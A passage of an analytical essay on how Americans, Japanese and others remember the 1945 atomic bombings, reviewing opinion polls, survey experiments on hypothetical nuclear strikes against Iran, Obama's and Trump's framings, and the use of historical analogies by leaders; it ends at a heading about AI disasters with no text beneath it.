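| American wishes | Opposed | In favor, at least for port calls and emergencies |

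Unlike Japan, West Germany let the United States station nuclear weapons on its territory, as Germany still does, and South Korea had them until 1991. All three countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and relied on the American umbrella. The comparison is imperfect, because West Germany and South Korea faced large armies across a land border, while the Americans could protect Japan with weapons on ships and, until 1972, on Okinawa. Still, the obvious difference is that Japanese voters remembered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the *Lucky Dragon*, and American and Japanese leaders had to plan around those memories. The scholars who studied the possibility of a Japanese bomb also listed public opposition among the obstacles, so they were already taking memory into account.

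Memory therefore seems to matter most for the third principle, which has the least other support. Earlier governments evaded it, and Takaichi's may now weaken it with an exception. Even so, the plan reported in November was to write the exception and still affirm all three principles. Takaichi had argued against the third principle before she took office, but as prime minister she has not proposed to abolish it.

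## What surveys show about American and Japanese opinion

Eisaku Sato's secrecy over Okinawa is indirect evidence of Japanese public opinion, but pollsters have asked people in both countries for their views directly. Americans are much less sure than they were in 1945 that the bombings were right, and most Japanese still condemn them. But many Americans choose a nuclear strike when researchers describe a hypothetical war in which it would save American soldiers.

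### American opinion since 1945

Right after the bombings, 85 percent of Americans told Gallup's interviewers that they approved. Some wanted more. In a poll that November, 53.5 percent supported dropping both bombs and another 22.7 percent wished the United States had dropped more of them, according to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*. The Pew Research Center sets its own results beside Gallup's:

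| Year | Pollster and method | Approved of the bombings or called them justified |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Gallup, face to face | 85% |
| 1990 | Gallup, phone | 53% |
| 1991 to 2005 | Gallup, phone, four polls | 53% to 59% |
| 2015 | Pew, phone | 56% |
| 2025 | Pew, online or phone | 35% |

American approval of the bombings fell by 32 points between 1945 and 1990. A drop that large almost certainly reflects a real shift in opinion, even though Gallup had switched from face-to-face to phone interviews. Approval hardly changed over the next 25 years, which included the fight over the Smithsonian's *Enola Gay* exhibit.

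The 21-point drop between 2015 and 2025 in the share of Americans who called the bombings justified is harder to interpret. Of the 5,044 adults Pew surveyed in June 2025, 35 percent said the bombings were justified, 31 percent said they were not, and 33 percent were not sure. Pew had not offered "not sure" as an answer in 2015. The Japan Times (2025) noted that the share calling the bombings unjustified had also fallen, from 34 percent in 2015, and attributed both declines to the new option. If Americans had simply turned against the bombings, that share should have risen. Pew also switched from phone interviews to a mostly self-completed format, which may have mattered because people may find it easier to admit uncertainty on a screen than to a stranger.

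A rough calculation suggests that the new option could explain part or all of the decline. In 2015 about 10 percent of respondents gave neither answer. If the same share had done so in 2025, and the other 90 percent had divided in the same proportions as the people who did choose a side that year, about 48 percent would have said "justified," eight points fewer than in 2015. But the unsure may lean one way. If everyone whom the old question would have pushed into choosing had said "justified," the total would have been about 59 percent, and there would have been no decline. Polls from the same year can also differ widely. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* gives 45 percent for 2015, 11 points below Pew's figure.

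The differences between groups in 2025 are more reliable, because everyone answered the same question. Fifty-one percent of men called the bombings justified, compared with 20 percent of women, and 43 percent of women were not sure. This gap between men and women was slightly wider than the one between Republicans (51 percent) and Democrats (23 percent), counting independents who lean toward each party. Conservative Republicans were the most likely to defend the bombings, with 61 percent calling them justified and 14 percent not justified, while moderate and liberal Republicans divided almost evenly. Half of liberal Democrats called them unjustified.

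Among Americans aged 65 and over, 48 percent said the atomic bombings were justified, according to Beyond Nuclear's *Americans still justify Hiroshima/Nagaski bombings* (2025). Among those aged 30 to 49, 29 percent said they were justified and 34 percent said they were not. Adults under 30 were more opposed, with 27 percent saying "justified" and 44 percent "not justified." If these younger adults keep their views as they age, approval will continue to fall, but one survey cannot show whether they will.

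Pew also asked about nuclear weapons in general, and 69 percent of Americans said that developing them had made the world less safe, while 10 percent said safer. When asked about their own country, 47 percent said the weapons had made it less safe and 26 percent said safer. Someone can regret the invention of nuclear weapons and still defend their use in 1945, as Henry Stimson did. At least 15 percent of Republicans must hold both views, because 51 percent called the bombings justified and 64 percent said that nuclear weapons had made the world less safe.

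All these polls treat the two bombings as one decision. In *New Poll Finds More Americans Question Atomic Bombings of 1945*, the journalist Greg Mitchell wishes that pollsters would ask about Hiroshima and Nagasaki separately. This would be useful because someone who believes the first bomb was necessary might doubt that the second, dropped three days later, was.

### What Japanese people say

NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, asks people whether they "still cannot forgive" the United States for dropping the bombs or think it was "unavoidable." Todaii (2025), a site for people learning Japanese, reproduces NHK's report on its latest survey. NHK mailed questionnaires to 3,600 adults between May and July 2025, and 1,989 replied. Of these, 67 percent said they could not forgive the bombings and 20 percent considered them unavoidable. In 2015, the figures were 49 and 40 percent.

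NHK warns against a simple comparison because it conducted the 2015 survey by phone and the 2025 survey by mail. Some people may have been reluctant to tell an interviewer that they could not forgive an ally, and people with strong feelings about the bombings may have been more likely to mail back the questionnaire. Unlike in the American case, a larger group of undecided people does not explain the change, since the share who chose neither answer was 11 percent in 2015 and 13 percent in 2025. Opinion may also have hardened, but these two surveys cannot show by how much.

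Even so, two in five respondents in 2015 said the bombings could not be helped. Fumio Kyuma had to resign as defense minister in 2007 for saying the same. Evidently, many people privately held a view that a minister could not express in public.

Survivors seem less likely than the Japanese public to say they cannot forgive the United States. TRT World's *Atomic bomb survivors in Japan fear nuclear weapons could be used again* (2025) reports that in a 2025 survey of about 1,500 hibakusha by the news agency Kyodo, 45.7 percent said they could not forgive the United States and 24.3 percent had "no special feelings." Kyodo offered different answer choices from NHK's, so the 21-point gap between the two polls is only suggestive. Still, people who have lived with the bombing for eighty years may well have more complicated feelings than people who learned about it at school.

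NHK's 20 percent and Pew's 35 percent come from different questions, so the gap between them does not show that Japanese people are only somewhat less favorable to the bombings than Americans. Pew asked respondents to judge the decision, while NHK asked them to choose between an emotion and a statement about necessity. A Japanese respondent could believe that the bombings were unavoidable in 1945 and still be unable to forgive them.

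NHK also found growing pessimism about disarmament. Asked what would happen to the world's nuclear weapons, 49 percent expected their number to stay the same or increase, up from 32 percent ten years earlier, and 2 percent thought the world could get rid of them completely. The same change of method applies to this ten-year comparison.

Knowledge of the basic dates is fading in Japan, but not everywhere. In a Japanese Red Cross online survey of 1,200 people in June 2025, 21.7 percent did not know the date of the Hiroshima bombing, 27 percent did not know Nagasaki's, and about a quarter did not know when the war ended, The Japan Times reported. In Hiroshima, the board of education surveys pupils every five years. Kyoren (2011) reported in *A-bombing date and time correctly identified by record low number of students* that only 33 percent of the older primary school pupils could give the date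 and time of the bombing, down almost 17 points in five years. By 2015 the figure had risen to 75.3 percent, the highest since the surveys began in 1995, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center (2016). A board member credited new teaching materials.

Schools can teach the date of the bombing more easily than they can replace the accounts children hear from their grandparents. Jiji Press' *Fading Family A-Bomb Memories Spur 2nd Generation in Hiroshima* reports that in the 2025 survey of 3,630 Hiroshima pupils, 19.8 percent of those in primary school had heard about the bombing from their grandparents, roughly half the share of a decade earlier.

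### Sagan and Valentino's experiment

When pollsters ask about Hiroshima, people judge a past event whose outcome they know. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017) studied what Americans would support if they faced a similar choice today. They used a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people different versions of a story and compare their answers.

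According to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, the participants read invented news articles about a war with Iran. In the articles, Iran breaks a nuclear agreement, the United States imposes sanctions, and Iranian aircraft attack an American aircraft carrier. The attack kills exactly as many Americans as Pearl Harbor did, though the articles don't include this comparison. Congress declares war, Iran refuses to surrender unconditionally, and the president orders an invasion. After 10,000 American soldiers have died, the military presents two options. The army can fight its way to Tehran, which would kill another 20,000 Americans, or aircraft can carry out a "shock strike" on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to force a surrender.

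Sagan and Valentino described a different strike to each group of respondents. One group read that a nuclear weapon would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, another that it would kill two million, and a third that conventional bombing would kill 100,000. They asked respondents which option they preferred and whether they would approve if the president ordered the strike.

Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey of Americans about a hypothetical nuclear strike. About 56 percent of those asked about a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians preferred to launch it, as did about 48 percent of those asked about one that would kill two million. In both groups, about 59 percent would have supported the president's decision to carry it out. Republicans, people over 60 and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to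 favor a strike.

Sagan told a Harvard audience that it was politically very significant that "people didn't drop off, even at killing two million people" (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). This is true of support for a president's decision to strike. When people were asked what they themselves preferred, support did drop, though by only eight points when the number of deaths rose twentyfold. Many Americans apparently would not have chosen the larger strike but would have supported a president who did.

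Sagan and Valentino concluded that Americans had not developed a strong taboo against nuclear weapons or against killing civilians. The evidence is stronger for the claim about civilians. CISAC's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a summary from Sagan's research center at Stanford, reports that 67 percent preferred the conventional bombing, which would kill 100,000 civilians. A smaller share, 56 percent, preferred a nuclear strike with the same death toll, so about one person in nine seems to have objected to the nuclear weapon itself. That suggests some resistance to nuclear weapons, but only a weak taboo at most.

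The scenario closely resembles Stimson's account of 1945. It includes a surprise attack, a demand for unconditional surrender, and, for these three groups, a choice between bombing a city and a bloody invasion. Historians dispute whether Truman faced that choice, but participants had to accept it as part of the story. Their answers therefore show how Americans respond to the choice Stimson described, not whether he described it correctly.

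### Later experiments

The results disturbed the psychologist Paul Slovic, who set out to repeat the study. In two national surveys, Slovic and colleagues (2020) found that people who supported the death penalty, gun rights, and harsh policies on immigration and abortion were also more willing to use a nuclear weapon on enemy civilians. They took this as a sign of punitiveness, a general wish to punish people who seem to deserve it.

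Slovic, the former nuclear strike adviser Daniel Post and three colleagues then ran a much larger version, published as *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). In autumn 2024 they gave 2,957 Americans one of 14 versions of the Iran scenario. The number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war continued ranged from 100 to 40,000, and two versions did not mention American deaths. The nuclear strike would kill either 100,000 or two million Iranian civilians. In all but two versions it would spare all the remaining soldiers.

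When the story did not mention American deaths, about one person in seven chose the strike, whether it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians or two million. Support rose above 20 percent when the story put 100 American soldiers at risk. With 40,000 at risk, 50 percent chose the strike if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 36 percent if it would kill two million. Some participants explained that 40,000 Americans seemed a reasonable exchange for 100,000 Iranians but not for two million.

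Even with twice as many soldiers at risk, support was lower than Sagan and Valentino had found. The participants in the newer study were paid volunteers from an online platform, most had been to college, and the researchers recruited equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, so their answers are not reliable as national percentages. The differences between versions are better evidence, because the researchers assigned the versions at random.

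The 2026 study also helps explain why women were much less willing than men to justify Hiroshima in Pew's survey, yet no less willing to support a strike on Iran in Sagan and Valentino's. Women supported a nuclear strike more often than men in all ten versions of the story in which it would prevent all of a stated number of American deaths, between 100 and 40,000. When the story did not mention such deaths, men supported a strike more often. Slovic and his colleagues think women felt more protective of the troops. Pew's question about Hiroshima did not mention soldiers either, which may be one reason so few women answered "justified."

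Their claim about politics is less convincing. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to choose a strike, but the difference almost vanished among people with similar punitiveness scores, so the researchers conclude that psychology explains the gap better than party does. However, their test of punitiveness included questions on closing the southern border, gun ownership, abortion and Confederate monuments, which are among the issues that most divide the two parties. A person's score therefore partly measures party loyalty, which the researchers acknowledge to some extent.

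Later in the survey, everyone could choose among the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger strike. The results depended on what people had seen first:

| First choice | Chose a nuclear strike at first | Chose either strike when both were available |
|---|---|---|
| Ground war or a strike killing 100,000 | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| Ground war or a strike killing two million | 27.6% | 40.0% |

The researchers emphasize the second row, where 169 people switched from the ground war to the smaller strike, which some called the better bomb. One wrote that it was "kind of like a bargain." Someone can consistently refuse to kill two million people to save the troops but agree to kill 100,000, so the switch need not reflect a bias. The last column is better evidence of one, because both groups had the same three options by then, yet those who had first considered the larger strike were eight points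 more willing to use a nuclear weapon. Considering two million deaths first seems to have made 100,000 look moderate.

Scientific American reports that in an experiment by Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, more people declined to launch any weapon when "don't launch" was a listed option than when they would have had to think of it themselves. Similarly, Pew's respondents became much more likely to say they were unsure once Pew offered that answer.

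### Which arguments change people's minds?

Other researchers have looked for information that lowers support. Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells, whose work the War Prevention Initiative describes, suspected that people approve of nuclear strikes partly because they cannot picture the results. In surveys from 2018, they gave some Americans vivid descriptions of a nuclear attack's effects on a city and its people. These participants became less likely to support a strike, as did those who read about the risk of nuclear retaliation, according to World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*. The hibakusha have been describing those effects since the 1950s for the same reason. The finding also suggests that the veterans who wanted the lunch box out of the Smithsonian were right to think such objects could change visitors' opinions.

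In real debates, however, people hear from both sides. In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, Sagan and Valentino (2025) therefore paired arguments for using nuclear weapons with arguments against using them. Most arguments had little effect once people had heard a reply. The exception was the warning that an American strike would set a precedent and encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that moral and legal arguments had much smaller effects than this warning.

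Many participants in the larger Iran study did have moral objections. *To 'use or not to use' nuclear weapons?* (Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the reasons they wrote in their own words. Nearly everyone who wrote that killing innocent people was wrong chose the ground war, as did nearly everyone who worried about precedent. Sagan and Valentino argue that a message works best when it tells people something they have not already considered. Most adults have already heard that killing civilians is wrong, and those persuaded by that argument probably oppose a strike before the survey begins.

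### Do people believe the bombs saved lives?

Polls about Hiroshima are a poor measure of how many Americans accept the argument that the bombs saved lives. Someone may call the bombings justified as payback for Pearl Harbor, without considering an invasion. Someone else may accept the argument and still believe that a government must never kill civilians on purpose. The decline from 85 percent shows that fewer Americans endorse the decision, but opinions may have changed about the facts, the morality or both.

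In the Iran experiments, the researchers supplied the facts and asked only for a decision. The argument still persuades many Americans when they accept its premises, and it persuades more of them as the number of soldiers who would otherwise die rises. In the 2026 study, participants divided evenly over a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians but spare 40,000 soldiers, the highest number tested. That number happens to match military planners' June 1945 estimate of American deaths in an invasion of Japan. Because support depends on the number, it is understandable that both sides have fought so hard over whether the true figure was 20,000 or half a million. But these results don't show how people would respond to half a million, since support may level off at higher numbers.

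The experiments also do not show that the American memory of Hiroshima causes this willingness. People in many countries might put their own soldiers ahead of foreign civilians, whatever they had learned about 1945. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give people in Japan an equivalent scenario with Japanese soldiers at risk. The participants were also answering a questionnaire about an imaginary war, whereas a president deciding on a real strike would have to consider retaliation, allies and how history would judge the decision.

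The Japanese results have a similar limitation. The 67 percent who cannot forgive the bombings may include both people who think of Japan only as a victim and people who condemn Japan's invasion of China as strongly as they condemn the bombings. A more useful survey would ask people in both countries how they think the war would have ended without the bombs, how many people would have died, and whether that would have justified using them.

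## Why the same event yields different lessons

Barack Obama went to Hiroshima in May 2016 to call for a world without nuclear weapons. Nine years later, Donald Trump cited Hiroshima as an example of a strike that ended a war. The two presidents described the events of August 1945 very differently, though they did not contradict each other on the facts. Each man's account may have led him to his lesson, or he may have chosen the account to suit a lesson he already held.

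### Obama in Hiroshima

Obama was the first sitting American president to visit Hiroshima. According to the transcript, *Remarks With Prime Minister Shinzo Abe of Japan* (Obama, 2016), he began by saying that 71 years earlier "death fell from the sky, and the world was changed," and that "a flash of light and a wall of fire destroyed a city." He never said that the United States had dropped the bomb. He used the word "dropped" once, with the plane as its subject, when he praised a survivor near the end for forgiving "a pilot who flew the plane that dropped the atomic bomb."

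Barack Obama spoke carefully about the war at Hiroshima in 2016. He mourned over 100,000 Japanese, "thousands of Koreans" and "a dozen Americans held prisoner." He began his history of war with early humans making blades from flint, rather than with Pearl Harbor or Manchuria, and attributed the world war to a "base instinct for domination or conquest" without saying which countries had acted on it. He did not discuss what would have happened without the bomb. His lesson was that the splitting of the atom "requires a moral revolution as well."

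Obama wanted to honor the dead without seeming to apologize for an act that many Americans consider justified, as PBS reported. An apology would have caused an uproar at home, and he could hardly defend the bombing in front of the cenotaph. He avoided both by not saying who dropped the bomb, much as the cenotaph's inscription leaves out its grammatical subject. This was good diplomacy, but it weakened his argument. He asked people to "look directly into the eye of history" and consider what to do differently, which is hard to do without mentioning that officials in Washington chose to bomb a city.

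Prime Minister Shinzo Abe praised Obama's "decision and courage" and said the visit gave hope to people all over the world. He spoke of the lives taken by "a single atomic bomb without mercy" but, like Obama, did not say whose bomb it was. Fortune (2016) called the ceremony "carefully choreographed" and noted that Obama had not apologized. Some Americans supplied what Obama had left out. *Obama Speaks at Hiroshima*, a report by the conservative news site The Washington Free Beacon, said the United States had dropped the bomb "to hasten the end of World War II." Trump, then running for president, asked on Twitter whether Obama ever brought up Pearl Harbor while in Japan.

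### Trump on the strikes against Iran

On June 22, 2025, American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites with conventional weapons, and Iran and Israel agreed to a ceasefire soon afterwards. Three days after the strikes, reporters at a NATO summit in The Hague asked Trump about a leaked intelligence report that the damage was only partial. "That hit ended the war," he said, according to the American Presidency Project's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Secretary General Mark Rutte* (2025). He didn't "want to use an example of Hiroshima," or of Nagasaki, but "that was essentially the same thing. That ended that war." Without the strikes, he added, the two sides would be "fighting right now."

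Trump concluded that the atomic bombings in 1945 and the American strikes on Iran in 2025 had each ended a war, because Japan surrendered within days of the bombings and the fighting with Iran stopped within days of the strikes. But the Soviet Union also attacked Japan in that week of August 1945, and Israel had been bombing Iran for more than a week before the United States joined in. The outcomes also differed, since Japan surrendered and submitted to occupation while Iran only agreed to stop shooting. "We think it's over," Trump said at the summit, according to CNN's *Trump Speaks at NATO Summit After Iran Strikes, Mideast Ceasefire* (2025). By the following spring the United States was fighting a new war with Iran. In June 2026 Trump signed a deal at Versailles that allowed 60 days to end it, and by mid-August that time was running out, according to WTOP News' *The 60-day deadline for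 an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026).

People in Hiroshima reacted immediately. On June 26 the city council passed a resolution against Trump's remarks, and about 50 survivors and children of survivors met in front of the A-Bomb Dome to adopt a letter of protest. According to Japan Press Weekly (2025), they sent it to the American embassy and to Japan's prime minister and foreign minister. The local newspaper's editorial *U.S. president should look squarely at catastrophic consequences of using nuclear weapons* (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, 2025) suggested that Trump thought of the bombings as "power" and not as "human tragedy."

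The editorial also criticized the Japanese government. Yoshimasa Hayashi, its chief spokesman, had spoken of the victims' suffering but said that experts should evaluate "the historical event." The government did not object to the remark by the president of the United States, which protects Japan, even though Fumio Kyuma had lost his post as defense minister in 2007 over a similar one.

In the United States, the journalist Greg Mitchell challenged the comparison. In *Hiroshima and Nagasaki Mayors Criticize Trump for Hailing Bomb Blasts* (Mitchell, 2025), he wrote that many people, including him, doubt that the atomic bombs ended the war or were the main reason it ended. He also reported that Hiroshima's mayor had invited Trump to visit.

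### Four accounts of the bombings

Trump's version is a brief form of the American account, in which the bombings saved lives, and Obama's is close to the Japanese one. Koreans, Chinese, and American critics of the bombings give other accounts.

According to Kwon, museums, newspapers and schoolbooks in South Korea have mostly treated the bombings as a cause of Japan's surrender and so of Korea's liberation. In August 1959 the *Chosun Ilbo*, a conservative newspaper, printed a photograph of the ruins of Hiroshima with the caption "One atomic bomb exterminated militarism from the face of the earth." The newspaper warned readers not to be carried away by Japanese "sentiment for peace." In 1995 the journalist Choi Jung-ho asked why Germans were silent about the bombing of Dresden while Japanese people talked so much about Hiroshima. He answered that the Japanese had forgotten 1931 and 1941 and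 "only remember 1945."

Chinese officials have said less about the bomb than about Japan's conduct in the war. When China's delegates expressed reservations about the A-Bomb Dome in 1996, they spoke of Asia's losses, not of whether Truman had been right. Korea differs from China in that thousands of Koreans died in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and their deaths are hard to fit into an account in which the bomb freed Korea.

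The historian Peter Kuznick, one of the American critics, led the petition against the Smithsonian's 2003 label. He borrows from the historian John Dower a distinction between a "heroic" American narrative, in which the bomb mercifully ended a good war, and a "tragic" one about the people it killed. Kuznick adds a third, apocalyptic narrative. It begins in the summer of 1942, when physicists working with J. Robert Oppenheimer worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to take any chance of that.

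Calculations eased that fear, but scientists and officials also foresaw an arms race. In April 1945 Stimson warned Truman that the bomb might destroy modern civilization. In May Oppenheimer told Stimson's committee that weapons thousands of times more powerful might be possible within three years. Kuznick charges that Truman heard such warnings and gambled with everyone's future anyway. The warnings are well documented, but it is much less clear that sparing Hiroshima would have prevented the arms race, since the Soviet Union already had spies in the American project and a bomb program of its own.

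| | American saved-lives account | Japanese victim and peace account | Korean and Chinese account | American critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose deaths count? | Those of Americans, and lately also Japanese and other Asians, in a longer war | Those of people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Those of people whom Japan conquered | Those of the bombs' victims and of everyone a later nuclear war might kill |
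| When does the story start? | December 1941 | The morning of August 6, 1945 | 1910 in Korea, 1931 or 1937 in China | 1942, or the summer of 1945, when Japan was looking for terms |
| Who acted? | Truman, because Japan would not surrender | Usually "the bomb" or "war" | Japan, which brought the bomb on itself | Truman and a few advisers, who ignored warnings |
| What would otherwise have happened? | An invasion | Usually not mentioned | More months or years of Japanese rule | A surrender without the bomb |
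| What follows from it? | Using a terrible weapon can be right | The world must abolish nuclear weapons | Japan must face what it did | Nobody can safely trust leaders with such weapons |

Each of these accounts starts with somebody else's wrongdoing. This is easiest to see in the first three columns, but the critics do it too. An account that begins with Japan looking for a way out of the war in 1945 leaves out the people who were still dying under Japanese occupation. Kuznick says these deaths played little if any part in Truman's calculations. He is probably right about Truman's motives, but that does not affect whether the bombs saved lives.

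People in several countries also avoid saying who dropped the bomb, for different reasons. In April 2026 the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki wrote to Trump about disarmament, in a letter published by the City of Hiroshima. They wrote that "the atomic bombs completely destroyed the cities." They were asking for his help and had no reason to accuse him. A caption in the *Chosun Ilbo* also credited the bomb rather than the people who dropped it, which made the caption more effective. General Leslie Groves described Truman as "a little boy on a toboggan," carried along by work that had started long before he took office. Truman himself took responsibility. "It was a terrible decision. But I made it," he wrote to his sister in 1948, in a letter that Kuznick quotes.

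The accounts only partly divide by country. Japanese peace activists and American critics mourn the same people and want the same policy, but the critics blame Truman by name, while Kuznick finds strikingly little open anti-Americanism in Japanese discussions of the bombings. Some of the Japanese students he meets on his summer courses even justify the bombings by pointing to Japan's wartime atrocities. Americans who defend the bombing agree with the *Chosun Ilbo* that it ended the war, but they value this mainly because it spared soldiers, whereas the Koreans value it because it brought them freedom.

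### Does the frame decide the lesson?

The last of the five questions that make up a frame is "What follows from it?", so every frame includes its lesson by definition. The claim that a frame determines its lesson is therefore only worth testing if we take the first four answers as given and ask whether they determine the fifth.

Kwon describes the difficulty facing South Koreans who oppose all nuclear weapons. If the bomb freed Korea, condemning it sounds like wishing for more years of Japanese rule. He sees two ways to resolve this. They can treat the bombs of 1945 as good and later bombs as bad, or they can deny that the bombing was meant to end the war and argue that the United States was seeking an advantage in the coming Cold War. Rhee Yeung-hee, a prominent South Korean intellectual, wrote that for people "liberated thanks to the atomic-bombing" the American reasoning was "the only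 right answer."

But Kwon's second way out does not work, because the bomb could have ended the war whatever Truman wanted from it. He also overlooks a third, in which a Korean agrees that the bomb brought liberation sooner but still believes that nobody may kill tens of thousands of civilians, even for that. The account makes this position awkward to defend at a ceremony for Korean independence, but not inconsistent or wrong. To draw a lesson from a story about 1945, people also need a belief about what governments may do to civilians, which the story does not supply.

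People can therefore accept the same account and want opposite things. Stimson defended the bombing and concluded that there must never be another war. In April 2026, during the war with Iran, the Fox News host Mark Levin listed American losses in the Second World War and said that they had "convinced Truman that we would lose a million men" without the bomb, once again turning Stimson's million casualties into a million dead. He described the war with Iran as "a war or a peace mission" to keep nuclear weapons from killing millions of Americans. The American Conservative's *Mark Levin Seems Upset We Haven't Nuked Iran* (2026) treated his remarks as a case for using nuclear weapons, as did the commentator Tucker Carlson. In an April 11 broadcast quoted in Media Matters' *Mark Levin* (2026), Levin brought up the atomic bombs again but said, "I'm not encouraging it. I'm asking about the law."

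Trump, who had compared his own strikes to Hiroshima, believed that the bomb had ended the war with Japan, but he refused to use it against Iran. He did not draw the conclusion that Levin's critics feared. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran* quotes him as saying that same month that nuclear weapons "should never be allowed to be used by anybody." It also reports that when a journalist asked about it again on August 31, he called the question stupid, since Iran was already "totally defeated militarily."

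The two governments' policies are another problem for the claim. The United States and Japan remember the bombings very differently, but both rely on nuclear deterrence. Japan would have left the American nuclear umbrella long ago if the memory of Hiroshima settled its policy. Obama asked nuclear powers to "escape the logic of fear," but in the same part of his speech he said that nations and their alliances "must possess the means to defend ourselves," and his government was then planning new bombers, submarines and missiles. Abe, standing next to him, called the partnership with the United States an "alliance of hope."

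### Japan's three ways of living with defeat

Even within Japan, people draw several lessons from the same war. The sociologist Akiko Hashimoto wrote in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2015) that Japanese war memories are far more varied than the "amnesia" that Western media describe, and that they include stories of "heroes, victims, and perpetrators," the subject of her book *The Long Defeat*. Her later article, *Nationalism, Pacifism, and Reconciliation* (Hashimoto, 2016), connects Japan's understandings of the war with three political programs.

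Nationalists feel humiliated by the defeat and want Japan to be strong and respected. In 2012 Abe's party published a draft constitution that would replace Article 9's ban on armed forces with a "National Defense Army." Pacifists think mainly of the people who suffered and distrust any government that talks of military necessity. In June 2004, after Japan had sent troops to Iraq, nine well-known intellectuals founded an association to protect Article 9, and ten years later it had more than 7,500 local groups. Reconciliationists, as Hashimoto calls them, focus on what Japan did to its neighbors and want to make amends. In 2005 a group of 54 scholars, teachers and citizens from Japan, China and South Korea published a history textbook in their three languages.

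The defeat itself did not determine which of these programs would prevail. Hashimoto's history suggests that circumstances as well as memory made some programs stronger than others. She dates the new politics of nationalism to a time of economic trouble and alarm over North Korean and Chinese missiles. The events of 1945 were the same, but Japan's situation had changed, and the nationalist story now suited it better.

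Abe could use more than one of these stories. In 2014 he told a newspaper that he expected a revised constitution by 2020 and wanted Japan to "fully recover its prestige." Two years later, in Hiroshima, he spoke like a pacifist, grieving for the victims and vowing to work for a world free of nuclear weapons. He may have meant both, though he seems to have chosen his words for the occasion. He left office in 2020 with Article 9 unchanged, partly because amending the constitution takes two thirds of both houses of the Diet and a referendum. But he also failed to persuade enough people to give up the pacifist lesson, even though he won repeated elections.

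### How leaders use the past

Political scientists have had the same argument about historical analogies. Yuen Foong Khong defines a historical analogy as the inference that two events from different times that are alike in one way may also be alike in others. Trump's remark about Hiroshima fits this definition. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Khong studied how President Lyndon Johnson's advisers reasoned in 1965 as they decided whether to fight in Vietnam. He argued that comparisons with earlier wars influenced their thinking by helping them judge what kind of problem they faced, how much was at stake, which policies might succeed and what could go wrong.

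The most important comparison was with Korea, where the United States had saved the South from a communist attack but had then advanced too far north and brought China into the war. Johnson's advisers concluded that they should intervene in Vietnam and escalate slowly. Khong argues that wanting to stop communism explains why Johnson intervened, but not why he preferred gradual bombing and a limited ground war to the heavier attacks that some generals recommended. Khong also found that officials used these comparisons in private, where they had no public to persuade.

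Taylor and Rourke (1995) came to the opposite conclusion in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, a study of the American debate over going to war with Iraq in 1991. Members of Congress argued from Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, and from Vietnam. Taylor and Rourke found that ideology and party decided the members' positions, and that the analogies were mostly "post-hoc justifications."

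The two studies can be reconciled because they examine different kinds of choices. Members of Congress had to vote for or against a war, and they could follow their party. Johnson's advisers had already ruled out losing Vietnam and were choosing among several ways to fight, which their general views did not settle. An analogy probably has the most influence over choices of the second kind. Jeffrey Record, in a paper on Munich and Vietnam, warned against relying too much on reasoning by analogy. The same analogy can also support very different arguments. Johnson used Munich to argue against conciliation in Vietnam, and Vladimir Putin has used it to justify attacking Ukraine.

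Even when a leader uses a historical analogy only as an excuse, it may persuade the public. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz 2024) reports three experiments in which a total of 4,444 Americans read about a president's response to a foreign crisis. The share who thought he had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher on average when he defended the policy with a historical analogy than when he did not. Analogies worked better than appeals to the president's gut feeling but no better than other reasoned arguments, such as the advice of experts.

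### Telling a cause from a justification

The timing suggests that both Trump and Stimson were justifying decisions already made. Trump compared his strikes to Hiroshima three days after ordering them, while he was defending their results, so the comparison probably did not cause the strikes. Stimson's article came a year and a half after the bombing. But an account that begins as one man's excuse can limit what later people are able to say. Stimson could choose how to describe the decision in 1947, but by 1994 the Smithsonian's curators could not describe it differently without a fight in Congress.

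Cases where a country's account of the bombings conflicts with its interests also help show which has more influence. One is Hayashi's answer to the question about Trump, which put the alliance first. Another is Japan's refusal to allow American nuclear weapons into the country, which is inconvenient for the alliance but has lasted, at least officially, since 1967. If the cabinet now writes an exception into its security strategy, that will be evidence that the account matters less than it did, whereas dropping the idea because of protests from Hiroshima and Nagasaki would be evidence that it still influences policy.

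Researchers could test the public's part in this by giving randomly chosen people in Japan, South Korea and the United States one of the four accounts, with the same facts in each, and then asking about a specific policy, such as letting an ally's nuclear-armed ships into port. If people who read different accounts gave the same answers, the frame would matter much less than many people fighting over museums believe. But reading one account is a weak substitute for a lifetime of anniversaries, so a small effect in the experiment would not rule out a large one in real life.

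The best evidence of leaders' thinking is what they said in private before they decided. Truman insisted in public that he had never lost sleep over the bomb. But on August 10, 1945, the day after Nagasaki, he told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt to the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like killing "all those kids." Truman gave up little by stopping, since Japan had just offered to surrender on one condition and the next bomb was not ready. Still, he was thinking of the bomb's victims when he gave the order, and he left them out when he later spoke of saving American lives.

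## How an AI disaster could be framed as a reason to race

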